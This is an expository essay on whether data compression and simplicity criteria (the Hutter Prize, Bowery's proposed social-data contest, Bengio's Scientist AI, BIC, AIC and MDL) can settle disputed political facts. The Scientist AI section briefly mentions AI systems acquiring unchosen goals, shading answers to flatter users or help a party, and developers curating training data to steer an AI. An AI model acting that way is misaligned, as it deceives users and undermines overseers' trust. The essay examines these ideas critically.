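Bowery's idea grew out of the Hutter Prize, a contest he organises with Matt Mahoney, who writes compression software, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who has funded it since 2006. Contestants try to shrink a fixed text file, which since 2020 has been the first gigabyte of a particular copy of English Wikipedia. According to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, the aim is to encourage progress towards general AI, because a compressor has to find regularities in the text, which takes something like intelligence.

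In the Hutter Prize, each contestant submits a compressed archive of a file of Wikipedia text and the program that unpacks it. The sizes of both count, so copying Wikipedia into the program would gain nothing. The total is an upper bound on the file's Kolmogorov complexity. An entry that beats the record by 3% earns 3% of €500,000, after at least 30 days for public comment. Anyone can run the program and check that the output matches, so the organisers do not have to judge whether an entry is insightful.

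The output has to match the original data exactly, including typing errors. The Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, a question-and-answer page, defends this rule with the example of people who type y for z because of their country's keyboard layout. Such errors are probably more common in some kinds of article than in others, and a compressor that finds the pattern saves space. If contestants could discard errors, someone would first have to decide what counts as an error, and in a political dispute each side would label the other side's data as errors.

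The same page explains why the prize counts program length, not the number of parameters. With a billion observations, BIC adds a penalty of about 15 bits per parameter, however many decimal places the parameter has, so a single parameter with enough digits could contain the whole file.

### A contest for social data

Bowery proposed applying the same test to a broad range of social data collected over many years in *Ockham's Guillotine* (2017). In a second work with the same title (2019), he turned this proposal into a prize. He wants to reduce what he calls the argument surface, the number of points people can dispute. Only two would remain: whether the theory behind compression is sound, and which data are relevant. He would avoid arguing about the second by letting everyone add whatever data they like.

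Bowery's forum post *The C-Prize Foundation* gives the fullest version of the plan. Influential people on every side of a controversy submit the data that support their position, and the organisers pool the data in one file. Anyone may then enter a program that reproduces the file, and contestants pay the cost of running their entries. If the output matches the file and the entry is smaller than the last winner's, the prize is paid automatically, perhaps in proportion to the reduction in size. The winning program counts as the best model until a smaller one replaces it.

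Bowery, writing as jabowery on the code-sharing site GitHub, argues in *Hume's Guillotine* that the best compression gives the best *causal* model, because the smallest program that generates the data captures the process that produced them. A billion digits of π appear random in ordinary statistical analysis, but a short program prints them all. The positions of three bodies orbiting each other are hard to summarise statistically but easy to generate from the laws of motion. Bowery thinks societies are also full of feedback, which researchers miss when they study one outcome at a time, such as crime or poverty. Some researchers already give many teams of analysts the same dataset to see how far their conclusions differ. Bowery would add the rule that the team that compresses the data best has the best model.

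Program length alone often cannot settle which of two things causes the other. For example, poor countries tend to have high birth rates. One program can store incomes and compute birth rates from them, with corrections, while another does the reverse, and the two may be equally long. An experiment could show which causal direction is right, but Bowery designed the contest for fields where experiments are rare.

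He is not neutral either. He calls his opponents "social pseudoscientists" and expects the contest to embarrass them. He could still lose under the rule, since a program's length does not depend on who sponsored the prize, but his opponents would have reason to want someone else to assemble the file.

### How bias is supposed to cost bits

Anyone could add biased data, but Bowery argues that the bias would be exposed because the data would fit badly with everything else. Suppose one source always reads too high by the same amount. A program can store the correction once and apply the same laws to this source as to all the others, which takes fewer bits than storing a separate set of laws for it. The shortest program therefore contains a small model of the bias, which anyone can read.

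*The C-Prize Foundation* describes an extreme case in which one company makes all the world's thermometers, which are accurate except that they show water boiling at 101°C. Every report of water's boiling point therefore gives the same wrong figure, and a majority vote would accept it. But 101°C does not fit the physical laws that account for all the other measurements, so the shortest program treats it as a quirk of the thermometers.

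The quirk is detectable because it affects only one substance. Compression would not detect a bias that affected all the data in the same way. If every household survey missed people without a fixed address, and no other record covered them, the shortest program would reproduce the surveys without correcting for the omission, because a correction would add bits and save none.

### The boiling-point example

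Bowery (2022), in *The Science of Algorithmic Bias vs the Industry of "Algorithmic Bias"*, gives a numerical example. Suppose 4,096 reports (2^12) put the boiling point of water at 99°C and 512 reports (2^9) put it at 100°C. A program that reproduces all the reports can treat 99°C as true and add a degree 512 times, or treat 100°C as true and subtract a degree 4,096 times. Adding a degree takes as many bits as subtracting one, but the program also has to store how many times to apply the correction, which takes about 9 bits for 512 and 12 for 4,096. The first program is three bits shorter, so the 100°C reports count as biased. Bowery compares this to voting, with each side's votes replaced by their logarithm.

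However, to reproduce reports that come in mixed order, the program must specify which ones to correct, not just how many. There are about 2^2313 ways to choose 512 reports out of 4,608, so flagging them takes about 2,300 bits. Flagging the other 4,096 takes the same number, because marking either group also identifies the other. The three-bit advantage disappears too, since a program that stores the total and one count can get the other by subtraction.

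The file doesn't need flags if it records which body of work each report came from. One rule, "add a degree to everything from the second group", then covers all 512 reports, and the same rule would cover five million. The opposite rule is just as short, so the two rules tie again.

If the code assumes that most reports are right, the majority's value gives a much shorter encoding. With 99°C as the true value, the code still needs about 2,300 bits. With 100°C, eight reports in nine are wrong, contrary to the code's assumption, so it needs at least one bit per report.

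| How the program treats the reports | Bits if 99°C is true | Bits if 100°C is true | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores only the number of corrections | 9 | 12 | 99°C, by 3 bits |
| Flags each corrected report | about 2,300 | about 2,300 | Tie |
| Applies one rule to a named source | a few | the same few | Tie |
| Flags reports, assuming that most are right | about 2,300 | about 4,600 | 99°C, by about 2,300 bits |

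The same 4,608 reports produce a tie, a slight preference or an overwhelming one, depending on how the program encodes the sources. The verdict in the last row comes from an assumption about how reliable people are, which can't be confirmed from the reports.

Bowery expects other measurements to decide such cases, and this is the stronger part of his argument. Water boils at 100°C at sea level and at about 99°C some 300 metres higher. If the file also contained air pressures, a single law could account for both sets of reports, so neither would have to be treated as biased, and that law would help to compress other data too. Without such links to other data, a program can print 99 for one group and 100 for the other without including a true boiling point.

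The choice of encoding also affects how well the contest resists manipulation. In *Hume's Guillotine*, Bowery argues that a dishonest party would need exponentially more biased data to outweigh the rest of the file. This follows if encoding the bias takes only a count of the false reports. Each doubling of that count then adds one bit, so overcoming a ten-bit disadvantage takes about a thousand times as many false reports. Under a code that assumes most reports are right, a simple majority of false reports is enough to win. Recording the sources gives the best protection because one rule can correct any number of reports from the same source, although a determined party could publish under many names.

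### Which data, and whose effort?

Mahoney raised several objections in a mailing-list exchange with Bowery in November 2025. He would like political questions to have objective answers, but he doubts that compression can supply them. He asked whether contestants would have to compress thousands of studies, millions of virus genomes and the location records of entire populations to judge whether covid-19 vaccines are safe and effective. Someone would have to decide whether to include studies funded by vaccine makers, and whether to trust the figures from Turkmenistan, which Mahoney describes as the only country to report no cases throughout the pandemic.

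If the organisers included everything, as Bowery suggests, they would not have to decide whom to trust. The program would then have to reproduce Turkmenistan's zeros, but a simple, isolated lie takes very few bits to reproduce. Naming one country out of about 200 takes fewer than 8 bits, and printing zeros takes hardly any more. "Turkmenistan had no cases" and "Turkmenistan reported no cases" both lead to the same zeros. The second explanation would justify the bits it takes only if it helped to compress other data, such as deaths or infections among travellers.

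Mahoney also points out that nobody can compute the shortest program, so the winning theory will be the one that people worked hardest to compress. He warns that social scientists could hide a few decisive bits in the choice of programming language. Bowery replies that each contestant's score should also include the length of a description of the language. Bowery recalls that Hutter objected to using the method on global warming, and sees merit in the objection because climate data are so vast. In a forum thread, *How To Nuke Large Language Model Bias?*, he concedes that choosing the data remains subjective. He still thinks a strict rule for everything after that choice would restrain dishonest researchers much as experimental controls do.

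### What the contests have produced

The Hutter Prize works as a compression contest. The smallest total size for the Wikipedia file fell from 116.7 million bytes in 2019 to 100.4 million by late July 2026. Three entries in the summer of 2026 earned about €47,600, more than all earlier winners combined. For two decades, the organisers have published rules, verified entries and paid winners without having to judge anyone's theory.

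The winning programs are hardly theories of anything. *cmix-obias*, David Freelan's winning entry from July 2026, builds on earlier compressors. Its new parts include a small correction network and 15 speed improvements, which left room for a larger neural network within the time limit. Bowery had hoped that compressing Wikipedia would expose its bias, but none of these parts identifies a biased article.

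Gwern, in *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, admires the rule but finds that it has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI. The contest shuts out the large models that drive progress because it counts the program's size. A model that is a terabyte bigger and saves a hundredth of a bit per byte would have to compress about 800 terabytes of text to make up for its extra size, and the contest file has one gigabyte. In a contest on social data, the same rule would penalize entrants for using outside knowledge, such as economic theory, unless it saved more space in the compressed file than it added to the program. Gwern would instead score entrants on how well they predict future edits to Wikipedia.

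Bowery has had less success with social data. By his account, he suggested a prize to modellers at Oxford early in the covid-19 pandemic, and one of them replied that it was equivalent to using BIC. That is wrong in general, because BIC cannot compare arbitrary programs, though the two methods might well agree when comparing a few similar models. His GitHub page offers a first dataset, a table of demographic, economic and crime statistics for American states and counties with 3,199 rows and 6,624 columns. Nobody appears to have funded a prize for it.

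Tests on that table suggest that such a prize would reward finding regularities in bookkeeping, which explain nothing about crime or poverty. General-purpose compressors reduced the table to about 27 million bytes. Storing it by column and using each column to predict the next reduced it to 23.4 million. Predicting each state's total by adding up its counties is another obvious saving. The compressed table takes about 187 million bits, whereas the minimum-wage effect in the invented panel of 50 states shortened the data by only 3.49 bits. A contestant who found a better way to store rounded numbers could easily beat one who had found the true effect of the minimum wage.

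In 2025 Bowery turned to neural networks and announced a software package that lets developers train them to minimise an approximate description length. He announced it in replies to Hamzi (2025) in a mailing-list thread, *Planning the Second Symposium on Algorithmic Information Theory (AIT) & Machine Learning*. He also wrote there that searching for causes through the smallest program "may be a dead end", but thought it worth following far enough to find out.

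### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) start from a different worry, that AI systems trained to imitate people or pursue rewards may acquire goals nobody chose. As an alternative, they propose Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without trying to change it. Its world model generates theories to explain the data, and another part uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts keep track of their uncertainty. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop the idea.

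Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, published a formal version in July 2026. Someone asks the AI how probable a statement y is in a context x. The ideal answer is

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

where D_n stands for the n records in the training data and P_0 is the prior. The prior covers causal models, which are programs that specify how the truth of each statement depends on other statements and on chance. Bengio and colleagues want a broad and neutral prior, and the example they give is one that favours short descriptions, much as the universal prior does. A theory that needs a special clause for every state would start with far less weight than one that applies a single rule everywhere.

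Bengio and colleagues define an honest answer as one that reports this posterior probability, which depends on the prior, the class of models and the data, but not on the effects of giving the answer. A system that would change its answer to flatter the user or help a political party is not honest. The posterior is both the standard for belief and the target for truth, so no grader has to label answers to the minimum-wage question. Bengio and colleagues accept that honest answers can still be wrong when the data are thin or the prior is bad.

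Nobody can compute the posterior exactly, so a neural network, the Predictor, would learn to approximate it. The most worrying error is overconfidence. Bengio and colleagues count it as a failure if, for instance, the Predictor assigns a claim a probability above 95% when the true posterior is below 90%. They prove that such failures become vanishingly rare as training continues. The proof is short because it assumes that the Predictor converges on the posterior for nearly all the questions people will ask.

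### Treating claims as speech

Ordinary language models learn from text in which true and false sentences look alike. Scientist AI would learn from records labeled as either factual observations or communication acts. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. Everything else is a communication act, which records that a source made a claim at a particular time and place. The record "the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upwards" is true even though the society's claim is false. Published scientific theories also count as communication acts, so the AI need not accept a scientific consensus as fact.

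A system trained only on such records might learn what people say but not whether they are right. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues add a latent variable, a quantity that is not in the data and that the AI has to infer. Whenever a record has somebody asserting x, the AI must consider "x is true" as one possible reason for the assertion, and it can also consider others, such as a wish to persuade. A second network, the Explainer, generates these reasons, and the Predictor gives each a probability.

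In an invented example, a lobby group asserts that a higher minimum wage cut jobs in some city. The AI estimates a 90% chance that the group would assert this if it were true and an 80% chance if it were false. The Bayes factor is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, which raises a 50% probability to just 53%. Suppose the city's statistical office would have a 90% chance of reporting job losses if they had happened and a 20% chance if they had not. A report of losses from the office alone would raise a 50% probability to 82%. If the group asserts the losses and the office reports none, the probability falls to about 12%. A thousand reposts of the group's claim would add almost nothing, provided the AI recognises them as copies.

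The answer in this example depends on the estimates of reliability. The AI can learn how reliable a source is when measurements confirm or refute the source's other claims. When two camps contradict each other and few measurements bear on the dispute, a theory in which the first camp is reliable may fit the records about as well as one in which the second is. This is the same tie as with the flagged boiling-point reports. Scientist AI would answer with a probability that mostly reflects its prior, which is at least less misleading than declaring one camp right.

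Someone also has to sort the records into facts and claims. By default a record is a communication act, but designers can treat some scientific statements as facts, and Bengio and colleagues use "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact. Social statistics are harder to place. A police department's crime figures could enter the data as measurements or as something the police said. A politically captured developer could file one side's numbers as facts and the other side's as claims, and the posterior would then reflect that choice even though it was computed honestly from the evidence.

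### Contested claims and untested assumptions

Bengio and colleagues discuss contested claims directly, in response to a possible philosophical objection that their scheme assumes every such claim is either true or false. They reply that "Agent A said 'torture is wrong'" has a definite truth value even if "torture is wrong" has none, so the AI can learn from such statements without taking a position on torture. They guarantee accuracy only for claims that have a definite truth value, and they don't promise that the AI will converge on moral truth.

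This reply doesn't address the main difficulty with contested factual claims. Economists who disagree about the minimum wage mostly agree that their question has an answer. Once they define its terms, the guarantees cover the claim, and what matters is whether the assumptions behind those guarantees hold.

Bengio and colleagues assume that at least one model in the class is correct. They defend this assumption by making the class large enough to contain anything a program can express. This avoids the usual form of misspecification, in which every candidate model is false, but nobody can complete a search through so large a class. They also assume that, as data accumulate, they will eventually reveal everything about the causal structure that observation could reveal. Even then, their framework could not distinguish a model in which an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds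 from one in which the pounds determine the kilograms. That ambiguity is harmless, but the same problem could arise with income and birth rates, where the direction of causation matters.

The scheme also requires that nobody has curated the data to steer the AI. Bengio and colleagues think such an attack would be difficult and leave it outside their analysis, but in politics interested parties routinely fund studies and publish the favourable ones. Bowery does assume that people will cheat.

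The assumption that factual explanations compress the data best is perhaps the most doubtful one for political questions. The argument for it is that the world causes people's beliefs and beliefs cause what people write, so a single fact can explain many statements by many authors. "This compound is toxic" would account for laboratory reports, warning labels and news stories at once. On a polarised question, though, an author's party may predict what they write better than the facts do. "X is true" would then save few bits, and the AI could explain nearly all the text without settling whether X is true. Bengio and colleagues treat the assumption as something to test on a working system, and experiments that train models on contradictory text bear on it. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, someone asked Bengio which part would prove hardest, and he named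 a related weak point. The latent variables might drift away from the ordinary meaning of the sentences that name them, and he could not completely rule this out.

The July 2026 paper describes a design and reports no experiments on a working system. It lists what sorting records must achieve but gives no algorithm for doing it. Its accuracy results hold in the limit of unlimited data and computation. The finished Predictor would not start from an existing language model, but Bengio and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning one on sorted records would be a useful early test.

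### One winner or many theories

Bowery's contest selects only the shortest program, even if a rival is just one byte longer. Scientist AI is meant to keep every theory that remains plausible and average their answers. If two theories of the minimum wage compress the data almost equally well but disagree about jobs, the contest selects the one that compresses slightly better, while Scientist AI reports a probability between theirs.

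The Hutter Prize shows that a narrow win in compression would mean little. In July 2026 the record fell from 108.5 million bytes to 100.4 million within five days, a difference of 65 million bits, although the text being compressed had not changed. If the two programs had represented rival theories of society, the universal prior would have shifted the odds between them by a factor of 2 to the power of 65 million because one programmer had a better idea. Scientist AI would face the same problem, since it too can consider only the theories it finds, but it could at least report low confidence.

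Bowery's method is much easier to check than Scientist AI. Anyone with a suitable computer can unpack an archive and measure its size. Nobody can compute the posterior that Scientist AI approximates, so the public would have to trust the developer's account of the prior, the sorting of the records and the training.

A developer would still have to extract a truth target from the program that wins Bowery's contest. One way would be to delete the program's link between the minimum wage and jobs, let the rest of the program adjust, and count how many bits longer the archive becomes. Ten extra bits would correspond to odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the link, if the rest of the program were right.

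## Why should a shorter description be closer to the truth?

Bowery's contest and Scientist AI both rely on a link between brevity and truth that is not obvious. The philosopher Kevin Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, compares a fixed preference for simplicity to a thermometer with no mercury. The preference always favors the simple answer, however complex the world is, so it carries no information about the world. Anyone who defends it has to explain how it could still help find the truth.

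Bayesians can give simple theories higher priors, but doing so cannot justify preferring them. A subtler argument gives a simple theory and a complex one half the prior probability each. Suppose the simple theory can be true in one way and the complex theory in ten, and the data rule out everything except the simple theory and one version of the complex one, which fit equally well. The odds are now ten to one for the simple theory, because the complex theory's half was split evenly among ten versions. The Bayes factor penalises flexible models in the same way. Kelly objects that someone could just as fairly have given all eleven possibilities equal weight, and the odds would then be even. No data can settle whether the theories or their versions should get equal priors.

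### Short lists and lucky fits

A stronger argument, which Blumer and colleagues made famous in 1987, relies on counting and needs no prior. If no codeword may be the beginning of another, at most 2^20 hypotheses, about a million, can have descriptions of 20 bits or fewer. Suppose each is a rule that predicts, from a county's records, whether employment there will fall behind the neighbouring county's. A rule that is wrong about at least a tenth of all counties has at most a 0.9^200 chance, or 7 in 10 billion, of being right about 200 random counties. With a million rules, the chance that any such rule gets all 200 right is still below one in a thousand. A researcher who finds a 20-bit rule with a perfect record can therefore expect it to predict well in other counties. With 40-bit rules, there are about a trillion candidates, so hundreds of bad ones could have perfect records by luck, and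 the guarantee no longer holds.

The calculation depends only on how many rules there are. Any other list of a million rules would give the same protection, even if each rule took ten pages to write down. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who conceded in 1978 that simplicity's role was "only incidental to the analysis". Herrmann made the point in 2020 with an "Anti-Occam algorithm", which chooses from small sets of complicated hypotheses and has a parallel guarantee.

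Fixing a short list of candidate explanations before seeing the data is what protects the researcher. A political camp could do the same without a simplicity criterion, by publishing its list in advance. A camp that chose its description language after seeing the data would have no protection, because it could give its favourite explanation a short code.

Sterkenburg does defend a version of Occam's razor, the preference for simplicity, but he applies it to whole classes of hypotheses and measures each class by its capacity. Capacity is the size of the largest set of cases for which the class contains a hypothesis to match each possible combination of outcomes. It does not depend on how the hypotheses are written down, and it can differ sharply from the number of parameters. The curves sin(ax) have only one parameter, but their capacity is infinite because they can match any pattern of outcomes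 on arbitrarily large sets of cases. Capacity must be finite for performance on a large enough sample to be a reliable guide to performance on new cases from the same source, whatever that source is. The lower the capacity, the smaller the sample can be.

In a sequel, Sterkenburg (2026) extends this to methods that trade fit against simplicity within a larger class. His argument does not assume that the truth is simple, and it does not show that the class contains anything close to the truth. If every rule in a low-capacity class is bad, a researcher can at least find that out. These guarantees also assume that the cases are independent draws from one unchanging source, and data from neighbouring counties or successive years do not meet that condition.

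### Reaching the true model eventually

BIC is consistent, meaning it is guaranteed to eventually find the true model if that model is on the list, because its penalty for each extra parameter is ln n, which grows with the sample size n. When a parameter is really zero, including it improves the fit by about 1 on average on BIC's scale, however large the sample, while the penalty keeps growing. When the parameter is not zero, the improvement grows in proportion to n and overtakes the penalty.

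BIC may need many years of data before it accepts an effect. In the invented 50-state panel, it rejected the minimum-wage effect with 500 state-years of data. If the estimate stayed at 1.1 points and the standard error shrank as usual with more data, BIC would accept the effect after four more years. An effect a tenth as large would need about 2,400 years.

The guarantee is also no reason to choose ln n over other penalties. A penalty of √n would eventually find the true model too, and with 500 observations it would be about 22 instead of 6. Kelly adds that the effect of almost any initial bias disappears as data accumulate. He compares crediting a bias with the eventual discovery of the truth to saying that a flat tyre helps a driver get to work because the driver can fix it.

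### The universal prior's error bound

The corresponding theorem for the universal prior limits the error from the first observation onwards. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives a very short proof. The prior averages the predictions of all programs, so the probability M(x) that it gives to any data x is at least the contribution of a single program:

M(x) ≥ w × P(x)

Here w is the program's prior weight and P(x) is the probability that the program gives to the data. Taking logarithms turns this into

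−log2 M(x) ≤ −log2 P(x) + log2(1/w)

The left-hand side is the total log loss, which is the sum of minus the logarithm of the probability given to each outcome that occurred. If w is 2^(−K), this total exceeds the program's own loss by at most K bits, the program's length. If a 1,000-bit program describes how the world generates the data, the universal prior loses at most 1,000 bits more than someone who knew the program from the start. Over a million predictions, that difference is negligible. Over 500 yes-or-no predictions, the bound is useless, since saying 50% every time loses only 500 bits.

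The proof works for any weights. If a long program gets half the prior weight, the bound on the loss for that program is one bit. The loss stays low because the prior gave the true program some weight, however long that program is.

In a 2016 paper, Sterkenburg concluded that the universal prior cannot justify Occam's razor. He was criticising the argument that favouring short programs is a good way to predict because the prior favours them and predicts reliably whenever some program generates the data. But a prior that favours short programs is mathematically equivalent to one that gives some weight to, roughly, every source a computer can simulate. The preference for short programs therefore restates the assumption that a program generates the data. Citing the prior's reliability to support that preference is circular, because the reliability depends on the same assumption.

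Computable substitutes for the prior lose the guarantee. For any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence in which each symbol is one the predictor considered no more than 50% likely, so the predictor loses at least one bit at every step. Sven Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) adds that different computable approximations need not converge on the same predictions. People using different approximations could therefore keep disagreeing however much data they shared.

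Leuenberger (2025) takes the opposite view in *General Mathematical Proof of Occam's Razor; Upgrading Theoretical Physicists' Methodology*. Leuenberger gives every program that reproduces past observations equal weight in predicting what comes next. Nearly all of these programs are very long, but the prediction with the most weight is the one that the shortest programs make. The intuition is that short programs have more long versions. Adding 900 bits of padding to a 100-bit program gives 2^900 programs of 1,000 bits, while padding a 500-bit program to the same length gives only 2^500. However, weighting programs equally is itself a choice of prior, so Kelly's objection about fairness applies here too.

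### Predictive accuracy

In 1994 the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober defended simplicity on more modest grounds, as an aid to prediction. Data contain both a trend and noise, and a flexible family of curves will fit some of the noise, which won't recur. AIC's penalty for extra parameters corrects for this when the aim is to predict new data from the same source, so a researcher can prefer fewer parameters without assuming that the world is simple.

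Kelly accepts the statistics but denies that they bear on whether the chosen theory is true. Even if researchers knew the true theory, they would still have to estimate its many parameters from a limited sample, so an oversimplified theory might predict better. A model can also predict teenage employment well under today's laws without identifying the right causes, which it would need to predict the effects of a new law.

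BIC can fail at prediction too. *Counterexamples to Parsimony and BIC* describes pairs of models for which BIC, given enough data, will almost certainly choose the one with fewer parameters, even though the other predicts better.

Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, proved that any criterion sure to find the true model eventually has a larger worst-case error than AIC in large samples. Such a criterion has to become stricter as the sample grows, so that it stops accepting effects that are really zero. With a million observations, BIC requires a t-statistic above 3.7, so it will usually report zero for a real effect three standard errors in size. The squared error is then nine times the ordinary estimate's average, and the worst case grows without limit as the sample does. AIC's fixed threshold caps this error, but AIC will keep accepting some non-existent effects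 however large the sample.

*Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012) proposes a partial remedy: use the data to judge whether a model of fixed size is adequate, then apply BIC if it is and AIC if it isn't. In large samples this gives efficient predictions in both situations, but Yang's worst-case result still applies.

### Fewer reversals of opinion

Kelly's own defence of simplicity is that it avoids needless changes of mind on the way to the truth. Suppose a machine emits finitely many particles at unpredictable times, and researchers have to say how many there will be in total. A researcher who follows Occam's razor answers with the number seen so far, and changes that answer at most once per particle. A second researcher has seen two particles but answers "three". If no third particle appears, she must eventually go back to "two" or be wrong forever. If the third arrives after she has gone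 back, she has to return to "three". She has then made a reversal that the first researcher avoided, and she may still have to make every change that the first researcher makes. Kelly compares her to a lost driver who ignores a local's directions to the highway and has to make a U-turn, wherever she is going.

Policy effects resemble these particles, because small effects become visible only after a lot of data and no sample can rule out further ones. Kelly's argument therefore favours saying that a policy has no effect until the data show one. Following this rule minimises reversals in the worst case, but it does not give the probability that the current answer is true. An AI that followed it would avoid needless retractions but could still be wrong today. Under Kelly's rule, researchers should also suspend judgement unless one theory is uniquely the simplest, because picking one of two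 equally simple theories risks a needless reversal. Many political disputes may have no uniquely simplest theory.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi, a friend of Kelly's, prefers this justification to nearly all others, but in a notebook entry also called *Occam's Razor* he finds the theorems' definitions of "complexity" and "faster" less than compelling.

### When every candidate is false

BIC's consistency theorem requires one of the candidate models to be true, and in social data usually none is. Employment depends on thousands of things that no model includes, and survey figures are noisier in small states than in large ones. Statisticians commonly expected Bayesian methods to settle on the candidate closest to the truth in such cases. Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, constructed a case in which these methods never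 settle on that candidate.

The task is to predict a yes-or-no outcome with one rule from an endless list. With numbers that fit the theorem, the first rule is wrong 20% of the time and every other rule is wrong 35% of the time.

1. Seventy per cent of cases are hard. On these, each bad rule is right half the time, independently of the others. On easy cases the bad rules are all right.
2. Among 10,000 cases about 7,000 are hard, so a given bad rule has a perfect record with a probability of about 2^(−7,000). But the list is endless, and somewhere around the first 2^7,000 rules one will probably have a perfect record by luck.
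3. Naming that rule takes about 7,000 bits, and there are no errors left to correct.
4. Naming the good rule takes almost no bits, but specifying which 2,000 cases it gets wrong takes about 7,200.

MDL therefore picks the lucky rule, which will be wrong on about 35% of new cases. After 20,000 cases that rule has lost its perfect record, but another rule further down the list still has one, and its description takes about 14,000 bits, against 14,400 for the more accurate rule. This keeps happening however much data is added. Bayesian averaging over all the rules does no better, and the error rate can exceed that of the more accurate rule by nearly 16 percentage points.

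This failure requires a list with infinite capacity and a prior that falls slowly along it. It also requires the false assumption, built into the usual way of turning rules into probabilities, that the best rule's errors are pure noise. Here, the other rules' answers would help to predict those errors. If the assumption were true, Bayesian methods would find the best rule.

A different exchange rate between simplicity and fit avoids the trap as well. One method, based on the counting argument, adds to each rule's error rate a penalty of

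√((ln(1/w) + ln n) / 2n)

where w is the rule's prior weight. With 10,000 cases the lucky rule scores about 0.49 and the good rule about 0.22, so the good rule wins. Grünwald and Langford prove that this method always approaches the lowest error rate available on the list. Their example is therefore evidence against the way MDL and Bayesian methods weigh simplicity, and not against weighing it at all.

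Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found similar behaviour in ordinary regression. In their simplest experiment, the right answer is a flat line at zero. Each observation has an equal chance of being a noisy point scattered around the line or an exact point at x = 0, y = 0. The candidates are polynomials, from a flat line up to degree 50, and all assume equally large noise everywhere. The flat line is the simplest candidate and the best predictor, and about half the data lie exactly on it. Yet with 100 observations, the Bayesian average was a wiggly curve that predicted badly. In their experiments, the posterior moved to increasingly complex models as the sample grew.

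The assumption of equal noise causes the trouble. The flat line must use a single noise level, which is too high for the exact points and too low for the others. A blend of wiggly curves can do better if the curves all pass close to zero at x = 0 and diverge elsewhere, because its predictions are then narrow at the exact points and wide at the rest, which imitates the uneven noise. The blend describes the data in fewer bits than the best single candidate does, an effect Grünwald and van Ommen call hypercompression. The complex models therefore gain weight, even though their average is a worse guide to the line. The same method did very well when trained on the noisy points alone. AIC, BIC and cross-validation (testing models on data held back from the fitting) also had serious problems in this setting.

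Their repair is to give the data less influence, which statisticians call tempering. It raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

At η = 1 this is Bayes's rule, and at η = 0 the data never change anyone's beliefs. At η = 0.4, each bit saved in describing the data offsets only 0.4 bits of model description. In the 50-state panel, that would cut the gain in fit from 4.84 to 1.94, which is less than the penalty under AIC or either version of BIC.

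Their algorithm, SafeBayes, sets η by checking how well single models drawn from the posterior, rather than the blend, predict each new observation. For the polynomials, it set η to about 0.4. It did much better than ordinary Bayesian inference when the models were wrong and hardly worse when they were right. Grünwald and van Ommen leave open how often real data cause the problem. If each camp could pick its own η, the camps could disagree about that too, so a developer would have to commit to a rule like SafeBayes in advance.

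### Compression and generalisation in neural networks

Neural networks can have enough capacity to memorise their training data, yet they often do well on new data. Yang and colleagues asked whether compression explains this. They measure a network's prequential regret, which is the length of the data's prequential code minus the length of the same data when encoded with the trained network. They prove that, under certain conditions, the average regret is at least as large as the average number of bits needed to describe the trained network. A small regret then limits how much worse the network can do on test data than on its training data.

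Across 540 networks trained on a standard set of small photographs, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test performance, compared with 0.25 for an existing measure of how much information a network's parameters hold about the training data. The correlations were also about 0.9 or higher for another 99 networks trained on photographs with more categories.

Some of this correlation is built in, because the prequential code tests the network on each batch before training on it. The regret is therefore largely a sum of earlier versions of the gap it is supposed to track. Nobody can check the theorem's main condition directly, and three badly underfitted networks fell outside it.

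A bigger limitation for disputed facts is that the test photographs came from the same source as the training photographs. If every wolf in that source were labelled as a dog, a network that compressed the labels well would also label wolves as dogs, and there would be no gap between its training and test accuracy.

### The true model, the best predictor and the sign of an effect

A developer who wants an AI to tell the truth about the minimum wage could be asking for the true model, the best predictor or the correct sign of the effect. In the 50-state panel, BIC, which is used to identify the true model, left the effect out, while AIC, which is used to choose the best predictor, included it. If the effect is not exactly zero, the probability that it is negative is about 99%, even under BIC's very wide prior. These answers are consistent, but an AI rewarded in training for giving one would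 seem to contradict an AI rewarded for giving another.

Legislators mostly need to know the sign and size of a policy's effect. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls the broader relevance of Occam's razor to decision-making obscure, and a simplicity criterion can get the sign wrong. Suppose that raising the minimum wage lowers teenage employment by 1 point and a local boom raises it by 2. Suppose also that four in five of the states that raised their minimum wage were having a boom, and none of the other states were. A simpler model that leaves out booms will then tend to estimate that raising the minimum wage *increases* teenage employment by 0.6 points, because −1 + 0.8 × 2 = 0.6.

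If the data are so noisy that adjusting for booms improves the fit by only 4, BIC will leave booms out, because the penalty with 500 observations is 6.21. More data would eventually correct this, provided somebody had recorded the booms. Until then, the smaller model will predict employment quite well as long as booms and minimum-wage increases keep happening together, but it will mislead a legislator who wants to raise the minimum wage in a state that isn't having a boom.

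## How have simplicity criteria performed in the sciences?

Gregor Mendel's pea counts, from the 1860s, show how well a simplicity criterion can work. Mendel crossed round-seeded with wrinkled-seeded plants and let the offspring self-fertilise. The next generation had 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones. In one model, the expected proportion of wrinkled seeds is exactly a quarter. In a more flexible model, the proportion is estimated from the data, giving 25.3%. The adjustable proportion improves the fit by only 0.26 on BIC's scale, while the penalty for one parameter with 7,324 seeds is 8.90, so BIC favours the exact quarter by about 75 to 1. AIC also favours it. Biologists later found the mechanism behind the quarter. Each parent passes on one of its two copies of a gene at random, and a seed needs two "wrinkled" copies to wrinkle.

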